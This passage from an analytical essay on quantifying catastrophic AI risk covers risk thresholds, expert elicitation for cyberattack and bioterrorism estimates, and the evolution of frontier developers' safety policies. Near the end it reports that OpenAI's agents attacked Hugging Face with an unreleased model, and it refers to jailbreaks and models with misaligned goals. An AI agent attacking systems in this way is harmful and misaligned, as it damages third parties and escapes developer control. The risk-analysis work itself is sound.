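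Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a fairly ordinary fault in the cooling system, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified disturbances in normal operation, small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The team had therefore found some of the most important weak points, even though its total was unreliable. One accident is weak evidence about the total, since it is compatible with a wide range of frequencies.

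### What carries over to AI

SaferAI cites nuclear power as a success for quantification, arguing that poor early estimates forced experts to publish their methods, accept criticism and improve. This is broadly right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later updated the early study with one of five plants, and set up a special committee in 1989 to review the update. Today it combines probabilities with engineering judgement. But the improvement took a complaint from Congress and an independent review, and the NRC had misled the public in the meantime. An AI company that published an estimate without its method would risk the same problems.

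The precedent supports both sides. It supports the critics' case for making estimates, because the exercise revealed dangers that regulators were neglecting. But Campos also wanted to compare the total risk with a fixed limit, which requires an absolute probability, the kind of figure the reviewers trusted least. Even the NRC did not make meeting its later safety goals a condition for a licence.

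AI is also harder to analyse than a reactor. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep records, but nobody has comparable records of terrorists who tried to build a weapon with a chatbot's help. Some steps can be measured, such as how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. Reactors stayed much the same during the three years the reactor study took and the three more before the NRC accepted the main criticisms of it. AI companies replace their models within months, so an estimate made that slowly would describe systems that few people still use.

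### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company, or preferably a regulator, first states how much risk is acceptable. The company then models how an AI system could lead to harm, and works out which capability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. It then bases its decisions mainly on tests for that capability. It may also consider risk estimates directly when deciding on a release, as one factor among several, and could give them more weight as they improve.

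An invented example shows how the calculation runs backward from the limit. Suppose the limit for a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year. Two groups a year attempt one, and one in ten of them gets past the model's safeguards. Of the groups that succeed in making a weapon, one in twenty manages to kill that many people. If the model raises a group's chance of making the weapon by *p*, the added risk is:

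2 × 1/10 × *p* × 1/20 = *p*/100 per year

This reaches the limit when *p* is 1 percentage point. The company can set its capability threshold there and test whether a model reaches it by having novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help.

The compromise still needs all the numbers that people distrust. If there are really 20 groups a year, the threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points. The test may not help much either. Suppose novices never succeed without the model. Even if the model had reached the original threshold, more than a third of trials with 100 novices would have no successes. At 0.1 points, about nine in ten would have none. A company could easily mistake a trial with no successes for evidence of safety.

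The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption matters, and a government with better intelligence can correct that assumption. If the severity of harm is hard to measure, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* allows a company to describe a harmful scenario in words and limit only its probability.

Companies also have to define what a limit covers. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, each 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A company that divided its risks into many categories and kept the same limit for each would accept a much larger total. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over twelve months, but note that this would exclude a weapon that takes several years to develop. For dangers that exist without AI, they prefer to limit the absolute increase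 that AI causes, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. They leave open whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include competitors' AI systems. Including them would let each company use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

One advantage of a limit is that a company sets it before seeing the estimate. The industry applies the same reasoning to thresholds in general, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without them. Koessler and colleagues weaken this advantage by letting a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimate, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure will usually find such reasons.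 This would be harder if, as they suggest, crossing a risk threshold required the company to notify its board or a regulator, possibly with a right of veto.

### What experts thought of thresholds

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University asked experts about these questions in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports that they invited 379 people, and that 166 took part and 116 of those finished. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

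| Statement, in shortened form | Mean |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| The limits of model evaluations are a challenge | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
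| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |

The experts agreed almost equally that risk estimates and capability tests are problematic. The scale measures agreement, not the size of a problem, so the two could still differ in reliability. But the result counts against the view that capability tests give companies a reliable basis for decisions, and against Koessler and colleagues' description of test results as significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. The experts' average rating on whether a risk threshold should work as a strict rule was exactly zero.

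Participants were also more enthusiastic about using risk thresholds directly in deployment decisions than about using them to set capability thresholds, which was the use Koessler and colleagues prioritized. Schuett worked on both the survey and the earlier paper, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. Schuett and colleagues caution that their survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool.

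People from the private sector were roughly neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. Participants as a whole agreed much more about who should set the thresholds. The statement that AI companies alone should do so scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements.

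## How likelihood estimates are made and what they have shown

Since 2025, researchers outside the AI companies have published several estimates of how much AI adds to the likelihood of cyberattacks and epidemics. Much as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, they split a scenario into steps and combine an estimate for each, but most of their figures are specialists' judgements.

### A small example

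In a hypothetical example, an analyst wants to know how much a new AI model raises the risk of ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. She narrows this to one scenario, a skilled gang attacking a large hospital, because no single success rate could sensibly cover every gang and victim. She then estimates the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

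Without AI, she expects two attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each:

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years

She thinks that the model would raise the chance of success to 3%:

2 × 0.03 = 0.06 successes a year, or one every 17 years

The model therefore adds 0.04 successes a year. Suppose its developer has safeguards that remove 90% of this increase:

0.02 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024 successes a year, or one every 42 years

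The safeguards remove 90% of the risk the model added, but total risk falls by only 60%, from 0.06 to 0.024, because most of the remaining risk existed before the model. A developer that announces a 90% reduction should state whether it means added risk or total risk.

If a successful attack costs $100 million, the expected damage is $2 million a year without AI, $6 million with it, and $2.4 million with the safeguards. These figures are less exact than they look. Suppose the analyst knows each of her three inputs only to within a factor of 3, so the true number of attempts could be anywhere from 0.67 to 6 a year. If her errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product is accurate to within a factor of about 7 (3 to the power √3). The $6 million could then be anything from about $0.9 million to $40 million. If all three errors are in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 3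 × 3 = 27, and the damage could be as high as $162 million. This can easily happen, since somebody who overrates hackers will probably overestimate all three inputs.

Real models have more inputs, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the damage exceeds any given amount. The average is usually higher than the median because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. In the example, it is about 60% higher if the factor of 3 covers 95% of the possibilities for each input.

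Comparing the risk with and without the model removes some of the uncertainty. If the model triples the chance that an attempt succeeds and affects nothing else, it triples the risk whether there are two attempts a year or twenty. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the model increases the risk without knowing how many attacks to expect. This is enough to decide which safeguards to build first, but not to judge whether the risk exceeds a limit.

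### Asking experts for the inputs

SaferAI tried this with real specialists in a small pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The pilot covered a single step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems must create malware that works there. Professional forecasters had earlier put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

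Murray and colleagues wanted to know how this chance depends on a model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help.

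Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates, and the uncertainty around them, from specialists. SaferAI used a version in which each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, discusses the group's answers, and then gives a second estimate alone. SaferAI averaged the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts do not have to agree.

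Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question. The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts worked in two groups, and this range does not show how much the groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The average is 48%, which none of them gave as an estimate. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second group pointed out that a puzzle is a neat, isolated task, while real malware development involves many connected problems at once. They also thought that few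 criminals know how to use a model well.

The two groups disagreed about what the puzzle score means, so a higher or lower score would not resolve their disagreement. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI. They argue that more puzzles of the same kind would not help.

The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. One expert began at 40% on the fourth puzzle and moved to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. Their arguments may have been good, but the expert may also have been uncomfortable disagreeing with them. The experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some felt had pushed their estimates upwards.

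Some experts also asked whether the model in the question could solve the puzzle once or every time. A model that solves a puzzle once in ten tries is much less useful to an attacker, so experts who assumed different success rates were answering different questions. To avoid this, SaferAI's later guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), specifies a success rate above nine in ten.

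### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI extended its modelling from one step of an attack to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals secrets. For each scenario, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. They broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and estimated the probability that each tactic succeeds if the earlier ones have.

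The figures for the situation without AI came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. The data were often several years old and mostly covered successful attacks, because criminals and victims are reluctant to publish their failures.

Estimating the figures for attackers who use AI took much more work. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to estimate up to ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and reasons for each of up to 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, it used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

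The simulation takes all its values from one expert before moving on to the next. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism carries through to the total instead of being cancelled out by another expert's optimism. This is a sensible way to handle an expert's errors when they lean in the same direction, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks SaferAI used. Existing models increased expected damage most in the amateur invoice fraud scenario, because they were already good at writing personal emails and researching victims. But AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, nor did it consistently increase the number of attacks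 more than their success.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that the tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that part of the apparent benefit came from the simulated experts expressing too little doubt. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ones SaferAI had used for the situation without AI. A narrower range leaves out the rare, very expensive attacks, so the average falls even if the most likely value stays the same.

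Nine human experts and five simulated ones estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger under the human estimates than under the simulated ones. If the human estimates are right, the eight scenarios without human experts may considerably understate the risk.

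But nobody knows whether these estimates are right. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without it, and the expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas a quantity such as the number of new criminals has no fixed upper limit.

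All nine scenarios assume that attackers have full access to the AI model with no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. The results therefore do not estimate residual risk, and a company could not compare them directly with a limit on that risk. SaferAI suggests adding the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards as another factor. It advises against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but considers them useful for setting priorities.

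### Estimates of epidemic risk

The likelihood of a human-caused epidemic is harder to estimate than that of a ransomware attack, because ransomware attacks are common and bioterrorism is very rare. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that likelihood.

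The median expert said 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The risk fell back to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the increase, but an AI company can provide only some of them, since it can't force DNA suppliers to screen.

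Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it. By the median expert's reasoning, the higher figure of 1.5% therefore already applied when the study came out.

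Luca Righetti, one of its authors, also built his own model at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers plan. He assumes no new safeguards.

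Righetti first estimates how many people could make such a virus and avoid being stopped. He gets about 89,000 without the AI help and 981,000 with it. He then estimates how many would try. For biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, he assumes 0.3 attempts per million people per year. For science and engineering graduates, he assumes 0.03, rising to 0.06 with AI. One attack in five would turn into an epidemic, with around 2.5 million deaths. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates:

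| Estimate, with 90% range | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to attack. Testing an AI model can't show how many of them would try, so he had to infer this from past terrorism and comparable events in other fields. Readers can substitute their own figure in an online version of his model.

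The reviewers' figures support Righetti's, but less strongly than eleven separate studies would, because the reviewers had read his analysis first and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. The reviewers' ranges in the table are medians of the ranges that individual reviewers gave, so they show how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed with each other.

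Even a very uncertain estimate can show whether a risk exceeds a limit if the two are far enough apart. The loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths was 1 in 10,000 per year. Righetti's central estimate with AI is 100 times this limit, and the bottom of his range is 15 times the limit. On these figures, a company could not defend a model with such capabilities and no safeguards by calling the estimate imprecise. However, his central estimate without AI is also 15 times the limit, so a company would need a separate limit on the increase in risk from AI, as Koessler and colleagues prefer.

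### A check against a laboratory trial

It will take a long time to check these epidemic estimates directly, because even if the annual risk is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. But researchers can check some of the assumptions behind the estimates, and have done so in one case.

In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. One group had the internet, and the other also had several AI models, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab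 Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it had no measurable effect. The forecasters who knew most about the laboratory work were the least accurate, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

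The result is only partly reassuring. The percentages correspond to about five successful people in one group and four in the other. With such small numbers, the trial is compatible with AI having raised the success rate by as much as 6 or 7 percentage points. This is below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, although he had a different virus and more highly educated people in mind. The trial could not have detected a rise of one point, which was enough to reach the limit in the previous section's invented example of a biological attack. Developers have also released much more capable models since the trial.

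The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A company that consulted only three of these forecasters could get very different estimates depending on which three it chose.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so some of this agreement may come from imitation.

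The forecasters changed their estimates less than the size of their error might suggest, though there are good reasons for this. They were predicting 2028, when models would be better, and accidents in professional laboratories do not depend on what novices can do. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median forecast only to 0.7%, roughly double the previous figure.

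The results of the two Forecasting Research Institute studies are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert thought that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists on the written test. The second survey took place after o3 had done so, but its median was still 0.3%. The participants and the exact questions differed, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. But the first study's forecasts of the risk at a given AI capability may have been too high, and companies would need this kind of forecast to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk.

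Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The second group in SaferAI's pilot had warned about this gap between tests and practice, but the laboratory trial concerned biology, so it can't show that they were right about malware.

### How developers state the level of risk

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at public attempts to estimate risk, including documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found that these attempts were largely limited to measuring models' capabilities.

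OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, which described the model's safety tests, included a scorecard rating the model's risk in several categories and a biological section with many separate measurements. In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues noted that readers could see that o1 posed greater risks than its predecessor, GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not translate any of these results into the likelihood of actual harm, so readers could not tell whether either model was acceptably safe.

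According to Righetti, OpenAI tried in 2024 to turn the results of a biological study into a threshold for "meaningful" risk and acknowledged that this was hard. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The warning is serious, but readers have to guess what counts as meaningful help. Righetti's threshold of another 10% of graduates is arbitrary too, but a trial can show whether a model has reached it.

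Righetti also compared his estimate with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the AI capabilities in his scenario would meet the definition. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI defines how bad an event has to be, while Righetti's figure is an average over many years without an epidemic and a few with millions of deaths. A fair comparison would require OpenAI to say how it weighs a small chance of an enormous disaster against a large chance of a smaller one.

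Developers can estimate likelihood in broad categories, which are more precise than vague words but don't require exact probabilities. The UK government's National Risk Register sorts dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks into categories of likelihood and impact. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as one for each order of magnitude. They think exact probabilities make little sense for AI, partly because engineers cannot split a model into parts with known failure rates. Assessors using their method record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

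Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they can hide real changes. In the hospital example, the model raised the number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, and the safeguards brought it down to 0.024. All three figures fall in the band from 0.01 to 0.1, so a report card that gave only the band would hide both effects. The developer should therefore report the increase separately, because the increase was 0.04 a year before safeguards and 0.004 after them, and these figures fall in different bands.

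Anthropic could use such bands in its Risk Reports, the periodic accounts of risks and safeguards that its policy has required since February 2026. It could define a "low" risk as, say, less than 1 in 10,000 per year. Readers would also need to know which event this refers to, whether it includes the effect of safeguards, and whether it covers one model or all AI. Righetti's 1.0% covers attacks by individuals and very small groups before any new safeguards, while the 0.4% from Williams and colleagues covers every large human-caused epidemic with strong safeguards in place. Without these details, a reader might take the two figures for conflicting estimates of the same risk.

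## Matching safeguards to risk, and the exceptions that let a company proceed

After the bakery owner bought separate tongs, she worked out the residual risk and compared it with her limit. If the risk had still been too high, she would have added another safeguard or stopped selling the buns. In standard practice, the limit determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Campos complained that developers in 2023 listed safeguards for each level of danger but never showed that these would reduce the risk enough.

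### Security at ASL-3

The complaint applies best to the protection of model weights. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely" to steal an ASL-3 model and that states could do so only at significant expense. It outlined measures such as a strict inventory of development software, cryptographic signatures on code, and sweeps of the premises for intrusions. An inspector could check whether Anthropic had taken these measures, but not how often thieves would still succeed.

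Anthropic wrote that if a malicious or careless actor got hold of an ASL-3 model, there would be "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse". So a state that spent enough could steal a model that someone might then use to cause the disaster Anthropic wanted to prevent. Anthropic did not estimate how likely this was.

The complaint is less fair to the safeguards for released models, because Anthropic set a test for them: experts had to attack the defences and fail. It also tied one safeguard directly to the harm by saying it would promptly fix any newly found way around the defences, for example in half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe.

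### Pairs of indicators

SaferAI answered in February 2025 with *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Campos co-wrote. The framework starts from a risk tolerance. It then uses a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, to connect this tolerance to two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test, signals the level of danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of users per month who get around the safeguards, signals how strong the safeguards are. The company sets these in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another.

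The paper gives one explicitly fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, the company needs "security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The paper has "damages below $500M", presumably a mistake for damage above that amount.) The security levels come from a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Level 3 should stop organised criminals, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable states.

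The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the pair, but it might look like this, with invented figures. Suppose thieves could take the weights and use the model, without any safeguards, to attack companies. Experts judge that if the model can solve 24 of the 40 puzzles, one theft in five would lead to $500 million in damage. They also estimate that the yearly chance of theft is 15% at security level 2 and 4% at level 3:

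Level 2: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3% a year

Level 3: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8% a year

Only level 3 keeps the risk below 1%. Suppose the next model solves 32 puzzles, and the experts think that 40% of thefts would cause this much damage. At level 3, the risk rises to 0.04 × 0.4 = 1.6% a year. The company has to reach level 4 or pause development, and the rule has no exception for a company whose rivals continue development.

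Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the company can't get beyond level 3, it can work backward to the most capable model it may build. With a 4% chance of theft and a limit of 1%, at most one theft in four may lead to the damage, so the company must stop at the score where experts expect one in four to do so. SaferAI thought this would be the usual situation, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

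The tolerance also works as a budget. In the example, theft uses 0.8 percentage points of the 1%, which leaves 0.2 for everything else, including misuse of the released model. SaferAI suggests that developers divide the budget among capabilities with experts' help, according to the expected benefits and the developers' own priorities. A company that mainly wants to sell a coding assistant could assign more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to biological risk.

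SaferAI did not claim that anyone could yet fill in such a pair reliably, and conceded that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given level of safeguards keeps the risk within the tolerance. For the most capable models, it also wanted evidence that a model that could cause harm will not do so. It suggested measuring, for example, what percentage of a model's internal components researchers can reverse-engineer, but noted that no process with strong guarantees existed in early 2025.

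Even so, the pairs improve on a list of measures because outsiders can calculate how a different estimate would change the risk, which they couldn't do if theft were only described as "unlikely". If an outsider thinks the chance of theft at level 3 is 10% rather than 4%, the risk in the first example rises to 2% and exceeds the limit.

### Required Safeguards in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, already had part of this structure, matching each capability threshold with a set of Required Safeguards. For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons, it needs both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard. These pairs resemble SaferAI's, but they have no stated limit or published risk model connecting the thresholds to the safeguards.

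Anthropic also replaced many of its specific measures with results it had to demonstrate. To release an ASL-3 model, it had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent and seriously dangerous help from it. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating "within the accepted risk range". Such evidence comes close to a key control indicator, though Anthropic did not say what the range was. For security, it expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work. That figure is easy to check, but it measures effort, and a company with a large security team can still have its model weights stolen.

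Version 2.0 gave a reason for not defending against states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm. This reasonably answers part of Campos's complaint, because a government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps novices. But Campos had also asked about a stolen model leaking to others, who might be novices.

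Anthropic had to make the case, with evidence in a Safeguards Report, that it had met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It promised not to train equally or more capable models until it met the security standard, but it could continue training without meeting the deployment standard, since that standard concerns use.

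In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic wrote in its change log that the dangers behind the standard did not justify protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the kind of biological catastrophe it had in mind would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

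The argument is plausible, but Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it relaxed the requirement just as it would have had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic that January, later wrote that some colleagues had thought the standard covered even technical staff with authorised access to the weights. He considered that level of protection unrealistic in the time available. A requirement can be both unnecessary and unachievable, but these two reasons for relaxing it have very different implications for residual risk. Anthropic could have shown that the first reason was sufficient by stating a risk limit and estimating the risk of insider theft.

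### Safety cases

Anthropic wrote that safety cases had inspired its new assessments. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author breaks that main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or other evidence. A reader who rejects one piece of evidence can then see which claims depended on it.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody with basic training will make a biological weapon with its model's help. While the model is weak, the developer can argue that it doesn't know enough to help, relying mostly on tests of the model. Once the model does know enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards stop people from getting that help and that thieves can't take the weights. If the model might also act against the developer's wishes, the developer needs a third argument. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that for a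 model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, it would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Campos had wanted. Under Anthropic's version 2.0, if the company cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has passed it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards under this rule in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not found that the risk was high. Nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence either way. Under the 2023 policy, the company could have responded to a triggered test by pausing, deciding that the test was too cautious, and writing a new one.

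A safety case still needs a definite claim to argue for, such as "The yearly risk of theft is below 5%", which evidence can support or undermine. The claim in Anthropic's policy was "The risk is acceptable", which lets whoever writes the case adjust the meaning of "acceptable" to suit the evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July with a model that was not yet public, so a safety case written for the release would have come too late. But a developer has less evidence during training because the model keeps changing. Under SaferAI's framework, the company would forecast before training which thresholds the model is likely to reach and prepare the safeguards, then repeat the tests during training.

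### Clauses about less careful rivals

All these rules can require a company to stop. The drafters worried that a careful company would stop while a careless one carried on, so they wrote exceptions. ARC Evals suggested one that Campos called the "white knight clause".

| Document | When the exception applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Other developers' scaling is unacceptably risky, and every other way of preventing the risk has failed | Admit to staff, board and governments that its own scaling is no longer safe; work for immediate limits on everyone |
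| Anthropic, version 1.0, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments; publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.0, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the total risk from AI; press the US government to regulate |
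| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts; announce the change; avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |

ARC Evals (now METR) demanded the most candour from a company that used the exception clause. The company would have to admit that AI systems, including its own, already posed a catastrophic risk. Few executives would want to sign such a statement, which might have discouraged misuse of the clause more than Campos allowed for. But the company would decide for itself whether the conditions applied.

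The clause in version 1.0 was much narrower. Anthropic gave a rogue state as its example of a bad actor, so an ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

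Thirteen months later, Anthropic accepted the reasoning it had ruled out in this footnote. In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, its own addition to the risk would be small, so it might lower its requirements. This marginal risk argument compares the world with and without one company's model and takes the other companies' models as given. The exception no longer required an emergency or prior consultation with a government, and it could apply before the rival passed the threshold. Anthropic put it in a footnote to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy, where many readers must have missed it.

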